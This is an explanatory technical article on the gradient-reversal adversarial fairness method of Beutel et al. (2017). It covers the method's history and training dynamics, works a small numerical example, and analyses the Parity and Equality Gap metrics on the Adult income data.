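# Gradient negation for fairness: the adversarial training method and fairness metrics of Beutel et al. (2017)

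## The problem: predicting fairly without knowing who belongs to which group

Gradient negation for fairness trains a neural network so that its predictions depend as little as possible on a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, a workshop paper from Google, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A second output, the adversary, learned to predict the person's gender from the network's internal numbers. They reversed the adversary's training signal before it reached the rest of the network, which pushed those numbers towards hiding gender. They then varied the examples on which the adversary trained, and argued that this choice determines which definition of fairness the model moves towards.

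### A network in two parts

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Beutel and colleagues split the formula into two parts. The encoder, g, turns an input X (such as one person's census record) into a list of numbers h, called the hidden representation. The prediction head, f, turns h into a prediction of the target label Y. The whole model is f(g(X)). Because the head receives only h, any information about X that is missing from h cannot affect the prediction.

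Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For yes-or-no labels, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If a person earns more than $50,000 and the model assigned that a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.2. With a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1.

The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, which lowers the loss a little. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, using the next few examples each time.

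Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the output and works backwards. It computes how the loss changes with the head's parameters and with each number in h, then uses the gradient at h to compute the gradient for every parameter in the encoder. The loss therefore affects the encoder only through the gradient at h. When a second head is placed on top of h, the gradients from the two heads add up at h. The 2017 method flips the sign of the second head's gradient before they are added.

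### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the simpler remedy of leaving gender out of the input, which they call "fairness through unawareness". The remaining features often contain "redundant encodings", from which a model can still work out the attribute.

The income data in the 2017 experiment, a public set of census records known as Adult, are a good example. One column gives a person's relationship status, and its values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal gender. They also reveal that the person is married, so *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), a study of attacks that recover private facts from trained models, dropped the column before testing whether an attacker could infer marital status. Other columns give weaker clues to gender. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware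 machine learning* (2021) found that both education and weekly working hours depend on sex in these records.

Features that each correlate only slightly with group membership can together predict it well. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a browsing history in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to classify anyone by, but a history contains many such visits. If two groups are the same size and a feature's average differs between them by a tenth of a standard deviation, the best possible guess of someone's group from that feature alone is right 52% of the time. With 100 independent features of the same kind, accuracy rises to 69%, and with 1,000 it reaches 94%.

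Real features are not independent, though, and this matters a good deal. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested whether enough data reveals race almost for certain, as the textbook picture suggests. They used the health records of about 5.2 million American patients whose race was on file. They trained a model to predict race from names and home locations, then added more than 1,000 further features, including diagnoses, insurance plans and vital signs. On a score where 1 is perfect, averaged so that every racial group counts equally, the extra features raised the result only from 0.585 to 0.621. Without names and locations, the extra features never did as well as names and locations alone. The textbook picture therefore did not hold in this setting. Deleting the attribute is still unreliable, because the few strong proxies were ordinary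 fields that many organisations hold.

Even an uncertain guess at gender can affect a model's predictions. If men in the training data earn more than women, then any feature that hints at gender also helps to predict income, and the gradient of the loss will push the model towards using it. The loss does not distinguish between features that bear directly on income and those that only stand in for gender. According to the textbook, a classifier trained without the attribute can be "essentially equivalent" to one trained with it. Some inputs have no gender column to delete, such as the photographs of the retina from which work cited in the same chapter predicted gender with very high accuracy.

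### Two things the method has to do without

If deleting the sensitive attribute, written Z, does not remove its influence, some procedure has to use Z to do so. Beutel and colleagues studied the case where Z is hard to obtain, both during training and when the model is in use.

In the paper's example, a recommender system predicts whether a user will click on an item. When the system is in use, its operator often does not know the user's race or age. The sensitive attribute may also belong to the item, such as its language or topic, which can be hard to determine too. Lending raises a similar difficulty. Cheng and colleagues note that many American lenders either do not collect data on race or are not allowed to under federal law.

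This rules out what was then the best-known fix. Hardt and colleagues correct a trained model's output without changing the model. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score above 620. Among people who would repay, this approves 80 of every 100 in one group but only 60 of every 100 in another. Lowering the second group's cut-off until its rate also reaches 80 gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups. (Stricter definitions of fairness may also require some randomness near the cut-off.) The procedure takes little compute, works on top of any model and needs no change to training. But the corrected prediction depends on both the score and the group, so someone has to know the group of each new applicant. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) explicitly states that the method assumes the true attribute is known for every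 data point.

The health records suggest that proxies, though they reveal a lot about group membership, are not reliable enough for correcting predictions person by person. Partial information is enough to tilt a model's predictions on average, but an individual correction needs the right group for each person, and guesses are worst for small groups. When Cheng and colleagues used their model to identify Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients from names and locations, it found 7% of them. Cut-offs chosen on such guesses would miss nearly all the people they were meant for.

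Woodworth, Gunasekar and Srebro (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that after-the-fact correction can be "highly suboptimal" even when the group is known. They concluded that non-discrimination has to be part of the learning process. (Srebro was also an author of the original correction.) The argument does not depend on missing data, but like the Google paper, it supports changing what the model learns.

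Z is also scarce during training. A company may have millions of examples with a known target label, because clicks are logged automatically, but only a few thousand for which it has paid someone to establish the sensitive attribute or persuaded users to disclose it. The shortage is worse for small groups. Beutel and colleagues give the example of a group that makes up 5% of the data. About 50 of every 1,000 random examples will come from that group, so collecting 1,000 members means labeling around 20,000 examples. They worry that a method for removing bias will then have too few examples of the people it is supposed to help, which is often what causes the bias in the first place.

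The method fits both restrictions. It uses Z only during training, and only for a subset of examples, the adversary's dataset S. After training, the adversary can be removed, and the remaining model takes only X as input.

### Where the idea came from

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a way to train one part of a network against another long before 2017, in a 1991 report and then in a 1992 journal paper, *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*. He wanted an encoder whose output numbers were statistically independent of one another, so that each captured a separate aspect of the input; fairness was not a goal. For each output number, a small predictor network learned to guess it from all the others, while the encoder learned to make those guesses fail. The predictors lowered a shared error measure and the encoder raised it. Schmidhuber remarked that once the gradient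 was computed, the two updates were "just a matter of flipping signs".

Those experiments showed that an encoder trained this way removes only the dependence that the opposing predictor can detect. For example, if the third number is the exclusive-or of the first two (1 when exactly one of them is 1), a linear predictor cannot detect the relationship, so training does not push the encoder to remove it.

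The best-known descendant of such contests is the generative adversarial network of 2014, in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The paper that introduced it described predictability minimization as only a side constraint on networks doing some other task. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, rejects this, pointing out that the networks in the 1990s experiments were trained only through the contest. The dispute is about credit, but the distinction matters here because the fairness method does have another task, predicting Y, and balancing that task against the contest is one of its main difficulties.

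The method's direct predecessor came from domain adaptation, where a developer has many labelled examples of one kind, such as computer-generated images, and wants a classifier that works on another kind, such as photographs, for which there are no labels. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) attached a second classifier to the hidden representation and trained it to predict which source an image came from. Between this classifier and the encoder they placed a "gradient reversal layer", which leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass. The encoder then learned features that helped predict the labels but not the source.

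They expected this to work because of a theorem. Roughly, the error on the new source is at most the error on the old one, plus a term for how easily a classifier can tell the two apart in the hidden representation, plus a constant. Making the sources harder to tell apart shrinks the middle term. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed the theory further and extended the experiments to product reviews and to recognising the same pedestrian across different image collections. Labels for the adversary were never scarce in this work, because a developer always knows which source an example came from.

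In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied adversarial training to fairness by having the adversary predict a sensitive attribute instead of the source of the data. They credited both Schmidhuber and Ganin's group, and noted that the groups defined by the attribute "can be thought of as different domains". Their system had an encoder, a prediction head, an adversary, and a decoder that rebuilt the input from h so that the representation would stay useful for other tasks. They alternated between one training step for the adversary and one for everything else, instead of using a gradient reversal layer.

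Their target was demographic parity, which requires both groups to receive positive predictions at the same rate. The adversary helps meet this target. A model that gives positive predictions to men more often than to women is also a crude detector of gender, because a positive prediction makes "man" the better guess. So if no detector of a given type works on the representation h, no prediction head of that type can give the groups very different rates of positive predictions. On the Adult data and a set of hospital records, they did better than the leading earlier method of learning fair representations in most comparisons.

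Beutel and colleagues describe their procedure as "closely related" to Edwards and Storkey's. They found that the earlier adversarial work was not precise about which definition of fairness it pursued or what data the adversary received. Edwards and Storkey considered missing target labels, but their algorithm requires the sensitive attribute in every training batch. Beutel and colleagues treat the adversary's dataset S as a design choice, varying its size, how many examples come from each group, and which target labels those examples have. For instance, an adversary trained only on people with high incomes pushes the encoder to hide gender only for those people.

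Two versions of the paper's abstract differ on how closely the results followed the theory. According to the workshop version, the data distribution "empirically drives the adversary's notion of fairness". The abstract on Google's research site, which lists only Beutel and Zhao (2017) as authors, instead reports "a gap between the theoretical implications and the empirical results". Both could be true if the choice of data moves a model in the predicted direction, but not as far as the theory predicts.

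## How gradient negation works, step by step

In Beutel et al.'s network, the adversary a takes h as input and outputs the probability that Z = 1, for example that the person is a man. Below, L_Y is the loss on the target label and L_Z is the adversary's loss on the sensitive attribute.

### Why adding the two losses fails

Engineers usually train one network for two tasks by minimising the sum of the losses, here L_Y + L_Z. Because a takes h as input, L_Z also depends on the encoder's parameters, so minimising this sum would train the encoder to make gender easier to predict from h.

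The method needs a to lower L_Z while g raises it. Beutel and colleagues get both from a single minimisation by placing a function J between the encoder and the adversary. They minimise

Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + Σ L_Z(a(J(g(x))), z)

where the first sum runs over the main training set and the second over S. J is a gradient reversal layer, which leaves h unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The developer chooses the adversarial weight λ.

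J is not a true mathematical function, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1. Ganin and Lempitsky call it a "pseudo-function" and define it by two incompatible equations. Programmers can still implement it by writing one rule for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. J is convenient because it lets standard libraries, which minimise one loss with one optimiser, train all three parts without modification.

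If μ is the step size, each training step does the following:

- It subtracts μ × (gradient of L_Y) from the parameters of f.
- It subtracts μ × (gradient of L_Z) from the parameters of a.
- It subtracts μ × (gradient of L_Y − λ × gradient of L_Z) from the parameters of g.

λ appears only in the encoder's update. The gradient reaches the adversary's own parameters before it passes through J, so the adversary learns at full strength whatever λ is. Published versions differ here. Ganin and colleagues print λ in the adversary's update as well, which means that a small λ would also slow the adversary down. For their deep image networks they fixed that factor at 1, so that the adversary trained as fast as the label head. Anyone copying their formulas should also watch the signs. Their combined objective puts a minus in front of L_Z and reverses the gradient too. Taken literally, the two minuses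 cancel in the encoder, which would learn to reveal the attribute while the adversary learned to get it wrong. The shorter 2014 paper has the sign right.

### One step with numbers

This example has a single input, x = 2, and leaves out the prediction head for now. The encoder multiplies x by a weight w = 0.5, so h = 1. The adversary multiplies h by its own weight v = 1 to get a score s = 1, then converts the score to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−s). The person has z = 1. The adversary assigns z = 1 a probability of 0.731, so its loss is 0.313.

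For this kind of output, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is the probability minus the right answer, 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Multiplying this by h gives the gradient for v, −0.269. Multiplying it by v gives the gradient for h, also −0.269, and multiplying that by x gives the gradient for w, −0.538. The gradients for v and w are both negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss.

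With a step size of 0.1, v rises to 1.027 whether or not the gradient is negated. An ordinary step also raises w. With λ = 1, J flips the sign of the encoder's gradient, so w falls by the same amount instead.

| | Before | After an ordinary step | After a reversed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weight w | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.446 |
| Adversary weight v | 1.000 | 1.027 | 1.027 |
| Hidden value h | 1.000 | 1.108 | 0.892 |
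| Probability given to z = 1 | 0.731 | 0.757 | 0.714 |
| Adversary's loss | 0.313 | 0.278 | 0.336 |

The reversed step updates both the adversary and the encoder. The adversary's update alone would have cut the loss to 0.306, and the encoder's alone would have raised it to 0.343. The encoder's update had the larger effect here partly because x = 2 doubled its gradient. With other inputs or step sizes, the adversary's could have had the larger effect.

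### The same procedure as a game

Lowering L_Z is the same as raising −λL_Z, so a single expression covers all three parts:

minimise over f and g, maximise over a: L_Y − λL_Z

This is a minimax game whose solution is a saddle point, where neither the adversary nor the encoder and prediction head can improve while the other side stays fixed.

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, argue that a three-player game describes gradient reversal better than a two-player game, because the encoder and the prediction head are separate networks. They construct a cost function with a point where neither network can improve by changing alone, although both could by changing together. That point is an equilibrium of the three-player game but not of the two-player game.

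Gradient negation updates all parts of the model at once, from the same forward pass, whereas Edwards and Storkey alternated the updates. In the small example above, alternating updates gives an adversary loss of 0.337 instead of 0.336. That difference hardly matters for one step but can matter over thousands.

Alternating updates also lets a developer skip some updates to the encoder or the adversary. Edwards and Storkey warn that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. The example shows why, because the gradient at h is the adversary's error times its weight v. At v = 0 the adversary has learned nothing and the gradient is zero. At v = 1 the gradient's size is 0.269. At v = 5 the adversary gives the right answer a probability close to 1, so its error is tiny and the gradient shrinks to 0.033. Edwards and Storkey tried skipping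 the adversary's updates when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped.

Simultaneous updates can perform as well as separate ones. In *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), a related adversarial method originally needed three separate training steps and a setting for how often to update the encoder. A gradient reversal layer replaced the three steps with one and removed the setting, and performance at labelling every pixel of an image stayed at the same level.

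### Why training can circle or diverge

Ordinary training minimizes one fixed loss function. In a minimax game, each side's updates change the loss function the other is optimizing, and the parameters can circle the solution without reaching it.

Suppose a small model has two gender groups of equal size, coded +1 and −1. Let h be w times the code, so that w measures how strongly the representation encodes gender, and let the adversary's score be v times h. The adversary's loss is then ln(1 + e^(−vw)) for everyone, which is roughly 0.693 − vw/2 when v and w are small. The adversary's updates therefore raise vw, while the encoder's reversed updates lower it. The solution is v = w = 0, where the representation contains no information about gender and the adversary gives it no weight.

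So near the solution, training reduces to a game whose loss is v times w. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to explain why adversarial training oscillates. If v and w both start at 1 and the step size is 0.1, the encoder first subtracts 0.1 × v from w, giving 0.9, and the adversary adds 0.1 × w to v, giving 1.1. Over further steps, w falls to zero, but v is still positive, so w becomes negative and the representation encodes gender again with the sign reversed. Then v starts to fall, and once it is negative, w rises again.

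The path is also a widening spiral. Each step is at right angles to the line joining the current point to the solution, so by Pythagoras it ends further away. The squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + η², where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, that is 1% per step, but after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. A smaller step slows the growth without stopping it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that, for games of this form in general, simultaneous updates diverge at any constant step size, while alternating updates stay within bounds if the step is small enough. In the v-times-w game, alternating updates still don't converge but orbit the solution indefinitely, though Gidel and colleagues prove that the average of the points visited approaches it.

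Real training is usually more stable than this because something also pulls the weights inwards, such as a penalty on large weights or the curvature of the label loss. Suppose each step also shrinks both weights by a fraction cη. The squared distance then changes by a factor of (1 − cη)² + η². With c = 0.1, a step size of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.990, so the weights spiral inwards. A step size of 0.3 gives 1.031, so they spiral outwards. The same model can therefore converge or diverge depending on the step size alone.

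Acuna and colleagues prove a version of this for gradient reversal. Close to an equilibrium, the motion combines shrinking at rate a (a negative number) with rotating at rate b. When rotation dominates, the step size has to stay below −2a/(b² − a²). In their worked example, a is −3 and b is about 99, so the limit is about 0.0006. The paper prints 0.0062, about ten times what its formula gives. With the same shrinkage and no rotation, steps of up to about 0.67 would be safe.

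A pull on one side can be enough. *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* (2023) shows that gradient methods generically converge from nearby starting points even when only part of the game has curvature. In the v-times-w game, a pull of strength c on w alone gives convergence for any step size below c. This is encouraging for gradient negation, where the label loss acts on the encoder but not on the adversary.

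Several remedies change how the step is computed. The look-ahead method computes the gradient at the point an ordinary step would reach, then applies it from the starting point. Gidel and colleagues show that this makes the v-times-w game converge. Acuna and colleagues instead average the gradients at the starting point and the look-ahead point, a standard technique (a Runge–Kutta method) for following a curved path accurately. Their method still drifts outwards on the v-times-w game, with the squared distance growing by 0.0025% per step at η = 0.1. But in their tests on handwritten digits it beat the look-ahead method, which could not train at step sizes above 0.006 and did worst of the methods tested. So the v-times-w game explains the instability well but is a poor guide to which remedy to choose.

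Their larger test adapted a model from computer-generated images to photographs. Changing the optimiser raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% with the basic gradient reversal method, and from 72.9% to 76.4% with a stronger method, which took 10,500 training steps instead of 29,500. Each step with the new optimiser needs a second gradient, so it took somewhat less than twice as long. These domain adaptation results show that the optimiser can limit how well the method works, but they do not measure fairness.

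Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of past gradients, known as momentum, so each update continues partly in the old direction. On a circular path, that direction points outwards. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026) prove in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* that Adam with simultaneous updates always diverges on games like v times w, whatever its settings. In more typical games, they find that less momentum allows convergence over a wider range of step sizes, the reverse of the usual advice for ordinary training. Developers who add an adversary to an existing model and keep its optimiser settings may therefore be using too much momentum.

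Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, add damping directly, with a correction that opposes the parameters' motion. They prove that with enough damping, the motion dies away near an equilibrium. The proof bounds only the parameters' speed, so the evidence that they stop in the right place is mostly experimental. In a toy game with one parameter on each side, their method makes the parameters spiral in to the equilibrium, whereas ordinary training makes them circle it forever.

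Convergence is much harder to guarantee without assuming that training starts close to the solution. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that alternating updates between two networks with one hidden layer each will very probably converge from suitably scaled random starting weights, if the layers are wide enough. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs. For 500 examples with 100 inputs, that ratio is 1.25 million before any constants, while Beutel and colleagues' hidden layer had 128 units. The theorem also doesn't cover networks arranged like theirs, where the adversary takes the encoder's output as its input. In practice, developers check whether training has settled by running it several times and comparing the results.

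The adversary's loss gives them some warning. With equal groups, an adversary that ignores h and always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693, and it can always fall back on that. A loss well above 0.693 therefore means that the encoder has outrun the adversary. In the small model this happens when v and w have opposite signs, and the representation still encodes gender at that moment. (A loss that sits steadily at 0.693 is not proof of success either, for reasons that a later section examines.)

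### What λ trades

When λ = 0, the adversary's gradient has no effect on the encoder, but the adversary still trains, so its accuracy shows how well Z can be predicted from h. A larger λ makes Z harder to predict from h but reduces accuracy on Y.

If the one-number network also has a prediction head with weight 0.5, the label loss for a person whose target label is 1 has a gradient of −0.189 at h, which pushes h up. The reversed gradient from the adversary is +0.269 × λ, which pushes h down. The two cancel at λ = 0.70. With a smaller λ, the next step increases h, which improves the prediction but reveals more about Z, and with a larger λ, it decreases h. The conflict is this sharp only because h is a single number. With more numbers, h can keep the information that helps to predict Y and drop what only identifies the group, as far as the two can be separated.

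The value 0.70 applies only to this example, since the balance depends on the size of both gradients, which change during training. Developers therefore choose λ by trial. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier with a gradient-reversed adversary that predicted which demographic group a post targeted. They tried five values of λ from 0 to 1 and settled on 0.5. Higher values narrowed the gap between groups in how well the model's explanations matched human ones, but modestly reduced classification performance. Beutel and colleagues also report that finer tuning of λ led to better compromises.

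λ can also change during training. An untrained adversary sends the encoder little but noise, so Ganin and colleagues started λ at 0 and raised it smoothly towards 1. It reached 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by halfway. They did not tune this schedule.

If λ is too large, the objective favours a useless encoder that outputs the same h for everyone. As Edwards and Storkey point out, such an encoder hides the sensitive attribute perfectly, but it also hides everything else, so the prediction head can only give every person the same probability. In Edwards and Storkey's system, the decoder also penalises this outcome, because it can't rebuild inputs from a constant. In the 2017 method, only the label loss penalises it, and the adversary's term can outweigh that loss. For example, if a quarter of people have a positive label and the two groups are equal in size, a constant representation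 gives a label loss of 0.562 and an adversary's loss of 0.693. A useful representation might have losses of 0.35 and 0.50, which give a lower value of L_Y − λL_Z only while λ is below about 1.1.

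## The Parity Gap and the Equality Gaps

To tune λ, a developer needs to measure how fair the model is. Beutel and colleagues used three measures, all calculated from counts of a classifier's right and wrong predictions in each group.

### Four counts and three gaps

In the income task, a positive label (Y = 1) means that a person earns more than $50,000, and a positive prediction (Ŷ = 1) means that the model expects this. Within a group z, every person falls under one of four counts:

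- TP_z (true positives): high earners whom the model predicts correctly
- FN_z (false negatives): high earners whom the model misses
- FP_z (false positives): low earners whom the model mistakes for high earners
- TN_z (true negatives): low earners whom the model predicts correctly

If N_z is the size of the group, the paper's two building blocks are:

ProbTrue_z = (TP_z + FP_z) / N_z

ProbCorrect_1,z = TP_z / (TP_z + FN_z)

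ProbCorrect_0,z = TN_z / (TN_z + FP_z)

ProbTrue is the share of the group that gets a positive prediction, right or wrong. ProbCorrect has one version for each true label. For high earners it is what other papers call the true positive rate. For low earners it is the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. The three measures are then differences between the groups:

Parity Gap = |ProbTrue_1 − ProbTrue_0|

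Equality Gap_1 = |ProbCorrect_1,1 − ProbCorrect_1,0|

Equality Gap_0 = |ProbCorrect_0,1 − ProbCorrect_0,0|

Each gap lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. A classifier can have the best possible Parity Gap and the worst possible Equality Gaps. Suppose half of each group earns more than $50,000, and a classifier is right about every man and wrong about every woman. Half the men and half the women get a positive prediction, so the Parity Gap is 0, but both Equality Gaps are 1. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) uses examples of this kind to prove that a Parity Gap of 0 places no limit on the Equality Gap for positive labels.

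### Whose definitions these are

A Parity Gap of 0 is demographic parity, a definition that was already common before 2016. Hardt and colleagues objected to it for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. And if the groups differ in their true labels, it rules out even a classifier that never makes a mistake.

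Hardt et al. (2016) proposed two alternatives to demographic parity that a perfect classifier always satisfies. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people who share the same true label. For yes-or-no labels, this means that both Equality Gaps are 0. Equality of opportunity is weaker because it applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as those who would repay a loan.

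The choice between these definitions can reduce a lender's profit. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues calculated how much of the maximum profit a lender could keep under each. Equality of opportunity left 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit more than equality of opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one whose scores were least informative.

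Beutel and colleagues added the three gaps, which turn yes-or-no conditions into quantities that can shrink during training. They also call the condition on low earners equality of opportunity "for the negative class", which widens the term, since Hardt and colleagues had reserved it for the advantaged outcome. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, adopted the wider usage and defined equality of opportunity for whichever label the developer picks.

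### The income data

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) contains 48,842 records from 1994. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced them to an annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, a survey of American households, and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used them. The notes that UCI distributed with the data put 32,561 records in the training file, which is also the total of the counts that Beutel and colleagues print:

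| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below $50,000 | 15,128 | 9,592 | 24,720 |
| Above $50,000 | 6,662 | 1,179 | 7,841 |
| Share above $50,000 (base rate) | 30.6% | 10.9% | 24.1% |

A perfect classifier would have no false positives or false negatives, so both Equality Gaps would be 0. Its rates of positive predictions would equal the base rates, 0.306 and 0.109, so its Parity Gap on these data would be 0.196 (the difference before rounding).

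The paper's text says that 16.5% of women earned over $50,000, but its table gives 10.9%. Other sources support the table. Zhang and colleagues' test data had 590 high earners among 5,421 women, also 10.9%, and Ding and colleagues put $50,000 at the 89th percentile of women's incomes. If 16.5% were right, a perfect classifier would have a Parity Gap of only 0.141, and the baseline model's gap of 0.1911 would seem to exaggerate the difference between men and women. With the correct figure of 10.9%, the baseline's gap roughly matches the difference in the data.

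These counts also show why the metrics are computed separately for each label. A model that predicts "low income" for everyone is correct for 89% of the women and 69% of the men. Ding and colleagues found that an ordinary logistic regression was 92.7% accurate on women and 85% accurate overall. Much of that difference comes from how few women are above the income threshold, so the higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model serves women better.

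### Rebuilding the baseline

For the model without an adversary, Beutel and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.8233, Equality Gaps of 0.1076 for low earners and 0.0589 for high earners, and a Parity Gap of 0.1911. They don't give the underlying rates for men and women, so the rates below are reconstructed from the published numbers.

Beutel et al. set the threshold, the score above which a prediction counts as positive, so that the overall share of positive predictions matched the training data. Predicted positives (TP + FP) then equal actual positives (TP + FN), so there are as many false positives as false negatives. The model is wrong about 17.67% of people, so each kind of error affects 8.835% of people. Dividing by the share of low earners, 0.759, gives an overall false positive rate of about 0.116. Dividing by the share of high earners, 0.241, gives a false negative rate of about 0.367.

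Each overall rate is an average of the men's rate and the women's, weighted by how many people of each gender have that label. Men are 61% of low earners and 85% of high earners. Knowing the average and the gap is enough to find both rates, once it is clear which group's rate is higher. If men have the higher rate of positive prediction for both labels, the results are:

| | Men | Women | Implied gap | Reported gap |
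|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbCorrect, high earners | 0.642 | 0.583 | 0.059 (input) | 0.0589 |
| ProbCorrect, low earners | 0.842 | 0.949 | 0.108 (input) | 0.1076 |
| ProbTrue | 0.306 | 0.109 | 0.197 | 0.1911 |

The last row serves as a check because the calculation did not use the reported Parity Gap. The calculated gap is within 0.006 of the reported one. An exact match would be surprising, since the reported figures are averages over ten training runs on a separate test set of 8,140 people, whose mix may differ slightly from the training file's.

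The check also confirms the assumption that the model mistook low-earning men for high earners more often than it did low-earning women, since the Parity Gap would otherwise be about 0.02 or less. It does not confirm the other assumption, that the model recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women. The reverse would imply a Parity Gap of 0.181, and the reported 0.1911 lies between that and the value implied by the original assumption. The best evidence comes from a similar model, Zhang and colleagues' classifier without debiasing, which recognised 63.3% of high-earning men and 55.1% of high-earning women, and also had a higher false positive rate for men.

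(Zhang and colleagues also print error rates for the 2017 model, but these can't describe the same baseline. Their gaps before debiasing are 0.068 for low earners and 0.118 for high earners, and on the Adult counts they would imply a Parity Gap of about 0.064.)

The table can also show where the Parity Gap comes from. Rivas and Frank start from an identity that holds in any group: the rate of positive predictions equals the base rate times the true positive rate, plus the share of negatives times the false positive rate. Subtracting one group's identity from the other's splits the Parity Gap into three parts. In the reconstructed baseline, 0.018 comes from the difference in true positive rates, 0.075 from the difference in false positive rates, and 0.105 from the difference in base rates. So if the model treated men as it now treats women with the same label, both Equality Gaps would close,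 but more than half of the Parity Gap would remain. All three gaps could close only if the base rates were equal or the model gave positive predictions to high and low earners equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

### Closing a gap by making people worse off

The Equality Gap for high earners in the reconstruction closes if women's rate rises from 0.583 to 0.642, if men's rate falls to 0.583, or if both fall to 0.3. The metric gives all three outcomes the same score. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making some groups worse off without helping anyone else. Its example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Once the developers have done what they can for Black patients, they could still shrink the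 gap by missing more cancers in white patients.

A model that predicts "low income" for everyone scores 0 on all three gaps and is still right 75.9% of the time on the Adult data. The 2017 threshold rule, which requires a positive prediction for 24.1% of people, excludes that model. But it allows a model that assigns those predictions at random, which also has gaps of 0 on average and an accuracy of 63.4%. The gaps therefore mean little unless accuracy is reported with them.

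However, accuracy doesn't show who is worse off after debiasing. Zhang and colleagues are unusual in printing the true and false positives and negatives for each gender, before and after debiasing with an adversary that saw the model's prediction and the true label. The gap for high earners fell from 0.082 to 0.011, nearly all of it because the model missed more high-earning men. It recognised 1,840 of them instead of 2,062, while the number of high-earning women it recognised rose only from 325 to 327. The number of low-earning women it mistook for high earners rose from 120 to 313, so almost all of the additional positive predictions for women were wrong. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%.

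This pattern does not always hold. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on 32 combinations of dataset (including Adult), sensitive attribute and model type. With adversarial debiasing, the advantaged group's average true positive rate fell from 0.704 to 0.654, while the disadvantaged group's rose from 0.605 to 0.649. They describe this as zero-sum and contrast it with image and language tasks, where earlier studies found that some methods reduced performance for every group. The results varied across the 32 cases, with adversarial debiasing significantly raising the disadvantaged group's rate in 16 and lowering it in 4.

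Whether a loss to one group is objectionable depends partly on whether positive predictions are scarce. If a lender can make only a fixed number of loans, more for women means fewer for men. The 2017 threshold rule has the same effect on ProbTrue. A cancer screening system has no comparable constraint that forces it to miss cancers in one group to find them in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates. A simpler precaution is to publish ProbCorrect for each group along with the gap, since readers can't work out the rates from the gap alone.

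### Losing the sign

Because the gaps are absolute values, a gap of 0.09 against women and a gap of 0.09 against men look identical. Rivas and Frank found a nearly identical case in the Adult data. They trained a small network to withstand deliberately altered inputs (a different technique that is also called adversarial training), then added a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. On unaltered data, the Parity Gap fell from 18.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the true positive rate for men minus that for women went from +8.74 points to −8.70. The Equality Gap would have barely changed, although the disadvantaged group had switched from women to men. The close match in size is a coincidence, since results varied by about five points between the three training runs, but the average difference also changed sign in every other version of the experiment as the limit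 tightened.

A parity measure can easily keep its sign. The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018), for example, computes parity as a signed difference, so a negative value means that the privileged group benefits more. The gaps in the 2017 paper have no sign, so the direction of the baseline's gap for high earners is ambiguous.

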